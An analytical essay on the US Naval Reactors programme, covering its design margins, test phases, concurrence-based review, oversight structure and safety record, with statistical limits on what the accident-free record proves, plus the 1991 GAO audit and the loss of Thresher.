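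NR requires spares for pumps, isolation valves and other parts that matter to safety. NASA's 2003 study of NR adds that a ship may not put off a repair because it has a spare. In the earlier example of two pumps, leaving the backup broken for a tenth of the year would make the loss of both about ten times as likely, which is as bad as the shared cause in that example.

Rickover thought in 1950 that a more powerful submarine should have two reactors, because his experience with conventional submarines had convinced him that the extra safety was worth the cost. The Navy built one, *Triton*, but its other nuclear submarines have a single reactor. Hewlett and Duncan point out that if the core fails at sea, no alternative system can take over. NR therefore has to rely on margin and the quality of the work to keep the core from failing.

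That quality was hard to get. Manufacturers of heavy equipment did not at first believe that NR meant its tolerances literally. NR's purchasing organisation sent engineers to live with suppliers for months. It also inspected finished units after every part had passed, and found faults that the earlier inspections had missed. According to the foreword to Duncan, Rickover would order completed work ripped out on the mere suspicion of a defect. Bad welds and poor materials still got past the inspectors. Wide margins help here too, since a pipe much stronger than necessary may hold despite a flaw.

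NR also tries to make failures develop slowly. NASA found that the design gives operators time to respond to a fault and to back each other up, and that faults in a naval reactor are very unlikely to cause major damage quickly. It contrasted this with the space shuttle, where a failure could become a catastrophe before anyone had time to act. NR limits alarms to those that need an operator's response, and crews do not routinely run a ship with unresolved alarms. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident began, and another 100 came on when it started.

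A later prototype, which started up in Idaho in 1965, could circulate its cooling water without pumps, because warm water rises and cooler water sinks to replace it. The plant floated in a basin, where operators could rock the hull to imitate the motion of the sea. The submarine *Narwhal* was the first to use the system, although it still needed pumps at high speed, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

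NR also designs its plants to withstand the shock of explosions in battle, a requirement that power stations do not have. Inspectors check that each component has enough clear space around it to move without striking another. The strength that protects a plant from a nearby explosion presumably also helps in a peacetime collision or grounding.

NR's designers may depart from an existing design only if they can show a clear benefit. The same rule applies to operating procedures, which the laboratories usually write by marking up old ones. While *Nautilus* was being built, the admiral in charge of ship construction gave a similar order, allowing only changes essential to the ship's safe operation. His main reason was the schedule, which Rickover had persuaded the shipyard to shorten by four months.

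The rule makes sense because years of service expose many of a part's faults, while those of a new part have yet to be found. The drawback is that an unnoticed flaw will pass from one class of ship to the next, so the whole fleet may share it. NR has still continued to develop new designs, and by 2003 it had produced 27 for 210 ships.

### How NR accepts a new design

NR headquarters begins a new plant design by sending its two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, a list of the functions the plant must perform. One laboratory leads the design, while the other takes charge of some components and independently reviews the lead laboratory's work. Headquarters does not normally recheck every calculation, but it can ask one laboratory to examine the other's in depth. Review by a separate laboratory is a stronger check than a second look by the same team, but the two laboratories share a customer and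 a training system, so they may also share some assumptions.

The engineers then calculate the possible damage to the plant, to people and to the environment in a long list of bad scenarios. They take these scenarios, which cover both too much power and too little cooling, from their own operating experience and from the civilian regulator's guidance for power stations. Different groups carry out separate analyses to lower the chance that all of them overlook the same weakness. Admiral Bowman, as director, told his staff to expect the worst.

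According to NASA, NR relies "principally on deterministic analysis and test" to predict whether a system will meet its requirements. The safety analysis report for a plant also estimates how likely various failures are, then calculates their effect on the public deterministically. NR therefore uses probability to judge failure scenarios, though it stops short of a full probabilistic risk assessment, and its safety case rests mainly on showing that the plant can survive those scenarios.

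Two civilian bodies review each new class of reactor: the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. They read the classified safety reports and compare the design with the best commercial practice. NASA notes that these two reviews are the only external safety assessment of the plants. NR itself approves the final design.

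Every newly built plant also has to pass a test programme with seven phases:

1. **Installation check.** Inspectors compare the pipes, components and wiring with the plans.
2. **Calibration.** Technicians set the instruments and run the fluid systems at the lowest temperature and pressure that will show whether the parts work.
3. **Tests within each system.** The crew operates each system by itself, at rising temperatures and pressures.
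4. **Tests between systems.** The systems run together, so that faults at the connections show up.
5. **Criticality.** The crew starts the chain reaction, and engineers compare its behaviour with the predictions.
6. **Final calibration.** Engineers adjust the nuclear instruments against the running reactor. Around this stage they also survey the radiation shielding and test the plant at different powers and through sudden changes in steam demand.
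7. **Sea trial.** The ship gets under way with the director of NR supervising the test.

Engineers set the acceptable range for each measurement in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Before the fifth phase, a team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director personally authorises the start of the reactor. Until then the core holds almost no fission products, so an error in the first four phases can wreck equipment but cannot release much radioactivity.

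### Reactors in harbour

In the early years the government protected the public from reactor accidents mainly by distance. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission's Reactor Safeguards Committee, a forerunner of today's advisory committee, proposed a rule of thumb for the empty zone around a reactor: its radius in miles should be 0.01 times the square root of the power in kilowatts of heat. A reactor of 50,000 kilowatts would need

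0.01 × √50,000 ≈ 2.2 miles.

The Idaho desert had room for that, but General Electric's sodium-cooled prototype stood at West Milton, New York, within about 20 miles of Schenectady. The company enclosed it in a steel sphere 225 feet across to contain any leak.

Neither solution works for a warship. *Nautilus* was based on the Connecticut coast with towns on both sides of the river, and no submarine can carry a 225-foot sphere. The reactor compartment and the hull would hold back some radioactivity, but the crew live inside the hull and cannot drive away from an accident. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Commission relied on isolation and engineered safeguards at its test site to limit the consequences of an accident, while Rickover's approach was to prevent accidents. He put his effort into perfect parts and, above all, competent people.

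Rickover also had a personal reason. The foreword to Duncan says he knew that even a small accident, of a kind other industries had suffered countless times, would end his career and badly delay the project.

The government's reviewers had no ready standard for a reactor that moved. They still examined the naval plants, including *Seawolf*'s, and the ships went into service from populated ports without an exclusion zone or a containment sphere. That left reviewers to judge the quality of the design, the crew and the operating rules. Unlike a power station, a ship can be towed out to sea, but that helps only if an accident develops slowly enough. The decision to let nuclear ships into harbour therefore depended heavily on trust in accident prevention, at a time when nobody could quantify how well it worked.

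### Worst cases that nobody listed

The main objection to NR's approach is that engineers choose the worst cases in advance, and a real accident may not be on their list. Several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine in ways nobody analysed. Civilian experience partly supports this objection. Designers of power stations had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk of a melted core.

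According to NASA, NR's answer is that there is no "silver bullet". No single method of analysis can guarantee that engineers have found every basic defect or interaction between systems, so NR puts its effort into rigorous engineering at every stage. This is a fair argument against relying on PRA alone, but few supporters of PRA propose doing so. A fault tree would probably find some combinations of failures that a fixed list leaves out.

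Full-scale testing is NR's more convincing reply to the critics. In the 1953 run, a faulty water control on the steam side made the reactor's power swing, which is the kind of interaction between systems that concerns them. The engineers found the problem by running the whole plant for days, and a 24-hour test would have ended before it began.

Tests of this length mostly catch common faults, though. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 hours of running, a 96-hour test has about a 9 percent chance of revealing it. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, the chance is about one in 1,000. Faults that rare are likely to appear only in a fleet of reactors running for decades, and crews will first encounter them at sea.

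## Who answers for a decision and who checks it

When a crew at sea finds a fault that testing missed, someone has to decide whether the ship can keep running and whether the rest of the fleet needs a different part. NR gives each such decision to a named engineer and asks many others to check it, and the director decides if they cannot agree.

### One director in two departments

From 1949 Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. Yang writes in *Rickover's Lessons* that this gave Rickover an advantage, because when the Commission turned him down he could reply that the Navy considered the matter a priority, and vice versa. The arrangement depended a good deal on Rickover himself and might have ended when he left, but President Reagan preserved it with Executive Order 12344 of 1 February 1982.

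The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one person in charge of both the Navy's and the Energy Department's halves of the programme. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. He may be a civilian, though every director so far has been a naval officer. The Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy appoint him, with the President's approval, for eight years, which NASA called the longest chartered term in the military. The Secretaries can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. Of the six directors between Rickover and Houston, four served about eight years and one served less than three.

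The director's authority covers research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance and disposal. It also covers safety, which includes setting and enforcing radiation standards for workers, crews and the public. He supervises the laboratories and has a say in who operates and maintains the reactors. He does not command the ships, whose captains take their orders from the fleet.

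On the Navy side, the director of Naval Reactors reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and can go to the Secretary of the Navy. On the Department of Energy side, he is a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency. He reports through its head to the Secretary of Energy, but *50 USC 2406* also gives him direct access to the Secretary.

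In October 1984 Congress enacted a single sentence keeping the order in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012), so a president cannot undo the arrangement just by signing another order. In December 2025 Congress moved that sentence to the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, without changing its wording (*Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

### What outsiders review

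A company that runs a civilian power station needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order it to shut down. NR needs no such licence, because its own director sets the safety standards, approves the designs and enforces the rules.

Outside bodies check parts of NR's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review each new class of reactor. State and federal environmental regulators can audit NR in any area that the law does not reserve for NR. Congress controls NR's budget and can send auditors. None of these bodies routinely inspects the reactors on ships in service. The board that examines each crew every year is independent of the ship's captain, but it applies standards set by NR's director.

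NR's safety therefore depends heavily on its internal checks. NASA described these in July 2003, and some details have probably changed since then. At that time, a Bechtel subsidiary ran the Bettis laboratory and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls. A single contractor now runs both, so when one laboratory reviews the other's work, the two teams have the same employer.

### A valve on its way through headquarters

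NR's headquarters had about 380 people in 2003, of whom 300 were engineers. Twenty-five section heads reported to the director. Some were responsible for a subject, such as valves or materials, and others for a class of ship. Group heads worked under them, followed by the engineers responsible for particular pieces of equipment. The sections overlapped on purpose, so that several would look at any one problem.

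An invented change to a valve illustrates how this system worked. An isolation valve in the primary loop lets the crew cut off a leaking section of pipe. Its sealing faces have a hard coating that contains cobalt. As the coating wears, it adds to the cobalt-60 in the water and so to the crew's radiation dose. Engineers at Bettis have found a cobalt-free coating and want to use it.

They have to propose this in writing. NR did its official business by letter, and nobody could act on an e-mail. Bettis's specialists review the proposal first. If one of them disagrees, the letter must describe the objection and explain why the laboratory did not accept it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the letter's author must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. A safety committee independent of the designers comments on major changes but cannot approve or reject them.

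The Bettis engineers are not allowed to ask headquarters in advance what it would accept. If they did, they might recommend whatever they expected headquarters to approve, and NR would lose a separate opinion.

At headquarters, the letter goes to the engineer responsible for the valve. She collects comments, questions Bettis and consults more experienced colleagues, but she decides what NR's reply should be and writes it herself. Suppose she approves the change.

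She then circulates her letter, a step NR staff called "tissuing". She lists the people who must concur, meaning agree in writing, and others who receive a copy for information. Anyone on the second list can ask to join the first, or name someone she has forgotten.

A pink copy goes to the director at the same time. According to Yang, Rickover took the "pinks" home every night. When his officers protested that they could not keep track of so much paper, he told them they had to know their own shops better than he did. If the director doubts a letter, he puts it on hold until the author, usually with her section head, has satisfied him.

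Each reviewer must be satisfied that the change is acceptable in his own subject and makes sense overall. The radiological controls engineer is pleased that the change removes the cobalt. The section that includes officers on shore duty from the fleet asks for a new maintenance procedure, and the author agrees. But the fluid systems engineer refuses to concur. In tests, valves with the new coating sometimes stuck after several hundred closings, and a valve that sticks open cannot isolate a leak. The author replies that no crew will ever close the valve that often.

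They take the argument to their section heads, who cannot settle it either. The fluid systems engineer then writes a dissent, and the director discusses both the dissent and the letter with them. He can order more work or decide at once. If he allows the new coating on one ship, with an inspection after a year, the author rewrites the letter, shows the changes to everyone who had already concurred, and sends the director another pink copy. Even after the final version goes out, NR expects Bettis and the shipyard to object if they see a technical problem in it.

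All this would take too long in an emergency, so urgent equipment problems had a shorter route, though it still required a written record and all the necessary reviews. In 2003, NR spent about 36 hours evaluating a circuit problem, then restricted how crews could run their plants while engineers developed a permanent repair. When time is short, NR tends to choose the more cautious course and relax it later if further analysis allows.

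Rank could also distort technical arguments in a military office. Rickover had everyone at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that an ensign could argue with a captain who knew less about materials.

### Who is responsible when everyone signs

When ten people sign a letter, each may count on the others to find mistakes, which can leave nobody responsible. Rickover listed responsibility among his nine principles of management and said that it "can only reside and inhere in a single individual". In his view, sharing or delegating it does not reduce a person's own responsibility. He said that if you could not point to the person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible.

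Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with concurrence, because the valve engineer, her section head, the reviewers and the director all answer for the new coating in some way. In practice, NR held the author and her section responsible for the whole decision, and expected reviewers to answer for their own checks. The author could not excuse a bad valve by saying everyone had approved it. NR also encouraged engineers to record the reasons for technical decisions in "Why?" documents, so that a successor could understand them years later.

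The same view of responsibility explains the position of the safety section, Reactor Safety and Analysis. Its head had no equipment to deliver, so he had less reason than most section heads to trade safety against cost. His staff produced the safety analyses that the civilian reviewers read, and kept up with problems at commercial power stations. They concurred in letters that affected safety, or at least received copies. But an objection from them carried no more weight than one from the valve or materials section.

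NR wanted the engineers who approved a valve to make sure for themselves that it was safe. If the safety section made the final decision, the engineers might rely on its approval and check less carefully.

NR did not settle disputes by vote, which makes the safety section's lack of a veto less important. Any section that had to concur could refuse and force the matter up to the director. The safety section could therefore delay a letter and have its objection heard, but the director could still overrule it.

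### After the valve goes to sea

Eight months later, the new valve sticks half open during a routine check, and the crew free it within a minute. Nobody is in danger, but the ship still has to report it. NR required a report whenever equipment or people did not perform as expected, and even administrative and training problems could lead to one.

The ship quickly gathers everyone involved for a "critique", a meeting to establish what happened and how. According to NASA, its purpose is only to find facts, not to assign blame. After the most significant events, senior managers usually hold a second meeting to discuss root causes, decide on lasting corrections and plan how to check whether the corrections worked.

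The ship's report groups the causes under procedures, material, personnel and design, and describes what the crew will do to prevent a repeat. Engineers at headquarters review it, the director gets a copy, and other parts of the programme receive it so they can take precautions. Congress's auditors looked through a sample of such reports in 1991.

NR pictured its problems as a pyramid, with many small deficiencies at the bottom, then near misses, then incidents, and a reactor accident at the tip. A captain had to report any incident directly to the director. Crews investigated the smallest events themselves, and outside examiners later checked the quality of those investigations.

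Naval Reactors expected that dealing with small problems would prevent large ones. In the course for future captains, one instructor taught about megacuries of radioactivity and the next about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. Because the programme has had no reactor accidents, it can learn only from its own lesser failures and from accidents elsewhere.

But small events give warning only of accidents that share their causes. A year with fewer blown fuses is little evidence about a hidden flaw in a weld. Crews also have reasons not to report problems. A captain who must write to an admiral about his own ship's mistake may be tempted to decide it was too minor to report. NR's promise not to assign blame is also hard to reconcile with Rickover's wish to identify the person responsible.

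NR gave its director several sources of information, so a manager who left out bad news risked the director reading it in someone else's letter. Heads of field offices and of the contractors spoke with him privately at least every two weeks, and also wrote to him that often. So did technical assistants in the field offices, which meant that he did not depend on their bosses for news. Captains wrote every three months when their ships were in operation and every month during maintenance. Anyone who wrote to the director also had to discuss the problem with the headquarters staff concerned, so that they could start work on it.

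### Inspectors on site

NR's field offices had about 70 people at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. At the shipyards, field office staff watched work on any of the three daily shifts, usually without warning, and could stop an unsafe operation. If a field office shut down a prototype reactor, it could not restart without the director's agreement. Such orders were rare, because the sites usually stopped the work first. For lesser problems, the inspector wrote a deficiency report, and at the laboratories the manager had a week to respond.

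People who work beside a contractor every day can start to see things the contractor's way. Yang reports that Rickover forbade his representatives to have dinner with contractors' staff or let their wives become friends. He told one, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs". The representatives' career paths also helped. Senior people from headquarters ran the field offices, and many later returned to the top jobs at headquarters, so they had good reason to care more about NR's opinion than the shipyard's.

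About 20 senior people from headquarters also inspected each shipyard and training site every two years. The site first had to assess its own weaknesses, and the field office wrote a separate assessment. The visiting team compared both assessments with its own findings. If the site had missed a problem, the team criticised the site for missing it as well as for the problem. The director presented the findings in person.

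The people who had written a requirement went along to see how well it worked. In the valve example, the engineer who approved the new coating might watch a fitter install a valve and discover that her instructions called for a tool that would not fit in the space. An auditor with a checklist could have recorded only that the fitter had not followed the instructions. But the engineer may be slow to see that her own requirement is unnecessary or wrong.

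Before major tests, auditors also traced selected critical parts to find out who had installed each one, who had inspected the work, what training those people had, and where the metal came from. A group from the shipyard, the field office, the crew and the design laboratory oversaw the testing of each new plant. The group's decisions had to be unanimous, and any member could stop a test that looked unsafe.

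### Fees without bonuses

In 2003 the government paid the contractors that ran the laboratories and bought the major equipment their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. Suppose a laboratory's fee is $5 million and its engineers want another test that would cost $2 million. The government would pay for the test, and the fee would stay the same either way. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor would keep the $2 million if it skipped the test. With a bonus for finishing early, it could lose money if the test delayed the work.

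This arrangement gave a contractor little reason to save money, so NR had to watch the costs itself. The contractor's main financial interest was doing work good enough to win the next contract.

NR did not use these terms everywhere. Suppliers of key components typically had fixed-price contracts, and shipbuilding contracts rewarded good performance on cost and schedule. NR had to rely more on inspection under these contracts. It used hand-picked inspectors from a Defense Department agency at critical suppliers, and they took technical direction from NR.

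### If the director is wrong

The director reads the letters, settles disputes, chooses the officers and authorises each new reactor's first start. Nobody in the programme can overrule him, even if he is overworked, misinformed or stubborn. When Rickover refused to stop the 1953 endurance run, no one at the site had the authority to overrule him. The director also has a lot to read. If captains still write as often as they did in 2003, today's 81 nuclear ships send him at least 324 letters a year, not counting the pink copies.

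Dividing the director's authority would create a different weakness. If separate offices designed the valve, operated it and judged its safety, each could assume that another had dealt with the sticking. The executive order also offers some protection against a poor director. He must have relevant experience, his term is limited, and the two Secretaries can remove him early if they both agree. Needing both makes it hard to dismiss a director for bringing unwelcome news, but also hard to remove one who has begun to do the job badly.

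Between appointments, the main protection is dissent, which depends much on the director's character. Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed, and he wanted important issues in writing because weaknesses that people miss in conversation become obvious on paper. Admiral Bowman said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. But a director who punished dissent would soon stop hearing any, even if every letter still circulated for concurrence. NR's system is therefore much better at catching an engineer's mistakes than the director's.

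### An office that regulates itself

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because critics thought the same agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. A separate regulator took over civilian reactors, but NR still has to both deliver ships and decide whether their reactors are safe, so it may be tempted to excuse a problem that would be slow or expensive to fix.

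Houston's visit to a naval shipyard in Maine in August 2026 shows how closely the two jobs are connected. He congratulated one team for refuelling a submarine nearly four weeks early and another for completing a second submarine's test programme in record time, according to Portsmouth Naval Shipyard's *Adm. Houston Visits PNSY, Recognizes Team Excellence*. Fast work can be safe, especially when a team has learned from earlier jobs, but the official who praised the shipyard's speed also decides whether its reactor work is good enough.

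According to NASA's report, NR says that managing its own projects keeps budgets and schedules from affecting reactor safety. Its project managers have technical training and answer for safety as well as cost, and no outside project manager can tell the engineers to hurry. NR is also responsible for each reactor for decades, so it has little to gain from a quick fix that fails later. These advantages do not remove the pressure from budgets and schedules. NR officials acknowledged in 2003 that they too had to do more with less and balance safety against productivity.

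A better argument for self-regulation is that an outside regulator would need to know as much about naval reactors as NR does, and would probably have to hire people from NR to get that knowledge. Many of its staff would then bring NR's assumptions with them.

Some made-up numbers show why that matters. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of missing a flaw. If they judge independently, all five miss it once in 32 times. Now suppose that one flaw in ten rests on an assumption that all five learned in the same school and none of them would question. The share of flaws that get through is then

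1/10 + (9/10 × 1/32) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percent. A sixth reviewer from the same school would reduce this only to about 11 percent. An outsider who did not share the assumption, and had an even chance of noticing any flaw, would reduce it to about 6 percent.

NR already gets some of this benefit when civilian reviewers examine a new design, but not once the ship is in service. Secrecy is a weak reason to keep civilian inspectors off the ships, since these reviewers already read classified safety reports.

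## The operating record and what it leaves out

There are no civilian inspectors on the ships, so most of what the public knows about the reactors' performance comes from NR's own totals. NR had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years when NASA studied the office in July 2003. The total had passed 7,100 by 2020, according to the Department of Energy (2021), and 7,600 by the end of 2024, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. The newest figure is in DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a military news story about a retirement in August 2025.

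| Date | Reactor-years (more than) | Miles steamed (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 5,400 | 128 million |
| 2020 | 7,100 | 166 million |
| End of 2024 | 7,600 | 177 million |
| August 2025 | 7,700 | 178 million |

Since 2003 the total has grown by about 100 a year, which is roughly the number of reactors in service. NR therefore seems to count a full year for each reactor, including months when the ship is in port or in a shipyard with its reactor off. A reactor that is off can still have an accident, because of decay heat or a mistake during maintenance, but fewer things can go wrong. Miles are a worse measure of risk, since a long voyage may involve no more start-ups and shutdowns than a short one.

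### What counts as an accident

According to Williams, no American vessel has ever had a reactor accident, or a radioactive release, "that has harmed human health or the environment". This could mean that no reactor accident has ever happened, or only that none has caused harm. The difference matters because some of a reactor's fuel could melt inside a sealed primary loop without hurting anyone.

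The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used a stricter test when it examined NR's land-based reactors. It defined a significant accident as one that degraded the fuel, and found none (GAO, 1991). Even this test leaves out events that most people would call accidents, such as a leak of radioactive water or, if the fuel stays intact, the loss of a submarine with everyone on board.

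Counts of smaller events would not show whether NR is improving. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, explain that as performance improved, NR redefined a radiological "incident" to include smaller and smaller deficiencies. This kept people paying attention to small mistakes, but it means that counts from different decades can't be compared.

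The Department of Energy has a more stable standard. It convenes an investigation board when an event gives someone 10 rem or more of external radiation. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. Naval Reactors reports that it has never had an event of that size.

### What a clean record can prove

An accident-free record cannot show that the risk is zero, but it can rule out high rates. Suppose every reactor has the same constant accident rate, r per year, and that reactors fail independently of each other. The chance of getting through n reactor-years without an accident is then e^(−rn). The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

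e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would very probably have been an accident by now.

| Reactor-years without an accident | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate per reactor |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 accidents a year |
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 5,400 | 0.056%, or 1 in 1,800 |
| 7,700 | 0.039%, or about 1 in 2,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At a rate of 1 accident in 2,600 reactor-years, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. NR's reactors may be far safer than that, but the record alone cannot show it. NR would need about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000, and reaching that total would take roughly another 220 years at the present pace. It would need 60,000 accident-free reactor-years to demonstrate the rate of 1 in 20,000 that the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated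 for commercial stations.

The top row of the table shows the operating record Rickover had when *Nautilus* first got under way in January 1955. It came mainly from the Idaho prototype, which had first run less than 22 months earlier. Statistically, that record could not rule out a rate of more than one accident per reactor per year. Even 100 reactor-years without an accident could not have ruled out nearly one accident a year across a fleet of 30 reactors.

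The record therefore could not have justified the early decisions to send these ships to sea and let them into populated harbours, and the good outcome does not show that the decisions were sound. Even if the true accident rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, the first 50 reactor-years would have had a 61 percent chance of passing without an accident.

The calculation also depends on its two assumptions. The accident rate has probably not been constant, because NR's reactors and crews have changed a great deal. The 3/n limit then applies to the average over the whole period, and good earlier decades could mask a recent deterioration. The clean record also contains little direct evidence about cores kept in service as long as NR now plans. NR designed the *Virginia* class of submarines to run for 33 years without refuelling, but the first entered service in October 2004. The next class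 of missile submarines should last more than 40 years on one core.

The reactors are also not fully independent. If twenty submarines each run for twenty years with the same weak part, and that part fails only in conditions none of them has met, their 400 reactor-years of operation provide very little information about it.

Near misses can provide much more evidence. In the earlier example of two pumps with a shared cause of failure, both fail about once in 1,000 demands, but at least one fails about once in 50. A fleet's operators could measure the more common event within a few years, study how often the cause could have disabled both pumps, and use the results to estimate how often both fail. NR's crews report faults like these, but the reports are not public.

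### Radiation doses and harbour water

NR publishes much more about radiation than about reactor faults. In 2025, shipyard workers received a combined 236 rem from naval reactors, an average of 0.009 rem each. People in the fleet received 104 rem, an average of 0.006 rem each. The combined total was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now operates 17 percent more nuclear ships.

NR adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal limit. According to Mueller and colleagues, nobody has exceeded it since 1969, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1980. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health checked the records at one naval shipyard in 1983, found them complete, and thought unreported accidents or exposures extremely unlikely.

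The low doses are a good result, but they are weak evidence about reactor accidents. Workers receive most of their dose during maintenance on plants that are shut down, when they are close to pipes containing cobalt-60. Low doses therefore show good shielding and careful planning of the work. A plant could have very low doses every day and still have a serious flaw in its emergency cooling.

The dose report is less complete on compensation. Its main table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the programme's history, of which 73 succeeded. In 2020, NR discovered that data from the Department of Veterans Affairs had been incomplete, and added 43 successful claims. Since 2023 it has left new claims to that department out of the table, saying that many of the awards have no scientific basis. A footnote reports 1,640 of these claims and 128 awards in 2025 alone, which is more awards than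 the table lists for the programme's whole history.

NR has a reasonable case on the science. Of the omitted 2025 claims, 89 percent involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. By the risk estimate that NR uses, if 10,000 workers each received 1 rem, radiation would cause about 4 cancer deaths, while about 2,000 workers would die of cancer anyway. The veterans' department also considers other factors, so an award does not prove that radiation caused the illness. But NR could have kept these awards in the table and explained why it disagreed with them. Leaving them out makes the table less useful as a check on NR, because NR decides which claims against itself to count.

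The headline figure in NR's environmental report is also very low. Since 1971, all NR's ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, according to Mueller and colleagues. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the seawater one submarine displaces. The figure leaves out carbon-14 and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The fleet releases less than 100 curies of carbon-14 a year and less than 200 curies of tritium, nearly all of the tritium far out at sea. NR argues that both give off weak radiation and that nature produces far more of them. This is a fair reason to treat them separately, but the headline figure covers only a tiny part of the radioactivity released.

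A Department of Energy laboratory checks samples from every monitored harbour at least once a year. The Environmental Protection Agency has also surveyed American harbours, and its results matched the Navy's.

### Who can verify the claim

Federal law restricts information about the design, testing, operation, maintenance and repair of naval reactors, and about the training of their crews. NR can withhold a document from the public even if it is not classified. Its deputy director told GAO that the secrecy was meant to protect the Navy's technical advantage, keep foreign ports open to its ships and stop nuclear technology from spreading. GAO's auditors agreed that secrecy was needed but thought it had added to public mistrust.

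Outsiders can still check for a large release of radioactivity. Anyone with the right instruments can test harbour water, and the Japanese government monitors the ports where American nuclear ships call. Fuel damage that stayed inside a ship would be much harder for outsiders to detect. The crew, NR and the shipyard that repaired the plant would know, and auditors with security clearances might find out if they asked for the right reports.

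A ruined core would still be difficult to hide for decades. A shipyard would have to replace the core or scrap the ship, and hundreds of people would know. Most of the operators NR has trained have left the Navy and could talk. The Soviet navy's reactor accidents eventually became public despite heavy secrecy. NR's claim is therefore quite credible for severe accidents. It is harder to be confident that no crew has ever had minor fuel damage, because far fewer people would need to know.

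### The 1991 audit

GAO carried out its review from January 1990 to February 1991, after employees and others alleged that NR's Knolls laboratory was unsafe. The auditors wrote to more than 4,000 people at Knolls and its subcontractors, offering to meet them at weekends or after work. They inspected the laboratories, watched safety drills at a prototype, and had a nuclear engineer examine the reactor designs and safety reports.

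They also read over 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports filed at the nine land-based prototypes over 247 reactor-years. The total works out to about one report per reactor per week, which suggests that the crews did report small problems. Typical reports described blown fuses, loose wires and students' mistakes. In one case, a student assigned to clean some fuses pulled out the wrong ones, and the reactor shut down automatically.

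The auditors read every report about certain safety systems, every report since 1983 that NR had marked as slightly more significant, and every report from 1988 onwards. This selection gave them a much better chance of finding a serious event than a random sample of the same size. They found no fuel damage and no basis for the allegations, and made no recommendations.

The review was not a whitewash, because it found several real problems:

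- **Asbestos.** In 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls prototype site worked for three months in air that exceeded federal limits. NR's own investigators blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work.
- **Reactor siting.** One Idaho prototype did not directly meet the federal rule on radiation at the site boundary after a hypothetical severe accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby.
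- **Unnecessary secrecy.** The auditors challenged the classification of 11 documents, and NR's classifiers agreed that 6 should not have been secret. One secret report described a mild electric shock from a vending machine.
- **Old waste.** Chemicals from past dumping had contaminated groundwater at both laboratories.

The asbestos case is the most revealing because NR had kept radiation doses low at the same sites for years, yet its discipline had evidently not spread on its own to a hazard outside its main concern. Knolls later rewrote its asbestos procedures to resemble its radiation controls.

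The audit covered the prototypes and laboratories but no ships, which is its greatest limitation. Crews at the prototypes seldom ran the reactors at full power during training, had contractors' experts beside them, and never had to manage an emergency deep under water. By the 3/n rule, 247 clean reactor-years put the upper limit at about 1.2 percent a year, so most of the evidence for NR's much lower limit comes from ships that GAO did not examine. The auditors also worked from what crews and contractors had written, and might not have noticed if someone had played down an event.

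### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher*, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 during a test dive about 200 miles off New England, soon after leaving a shipyard. The crew told their escort that they had minor difficulties and were trying to blow water out of the ballast tanks. A few minutes later, the escort heard the hull break up. All 112 crew and 17 civilians on board died, according to *A Culture of Safety*, a presentation by Eccles (2014), a retired rear admiral.

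The Navy's investigators concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Spray from the leak would have short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The ballast tanks then failed to empty fast enough, probably because moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the pipes. Later analysts have questioned whether there was a large leak, and some think an electrical fault shut down the reactor first. In both explanations, the ship was deep under water without its main propulsion when it needed to climb.

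The safety system on *Thresher*'s reactor may have worked as NR intended. It stopped the chain reaction, and samples the Navy took near the wreck between 1963 and 1998 showed no sign of radioactivity from the fuel. The loss is therefore not a reactor accident under NR's definition or GAO's. But the shutdown probably contributed to 129 deaths, so the loss is evidence against any broader claim that the reactors have never played a part in a fatal accident.

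The operating rules protected the reactor at the expense of the ship, and may have made things worse. After an automatic shutdown, they required the crew to close the valves that carried steam out of the steam generators. This kept the plant from cooling too quickly, which would have strained the metal and added reactivity, but it also cut off steam that could have turned the propeller for a few more minutes. Restarting the reactor was also slow. After the loss, NR introduced a faster restart and allowed crews to use some of the remaining steam.

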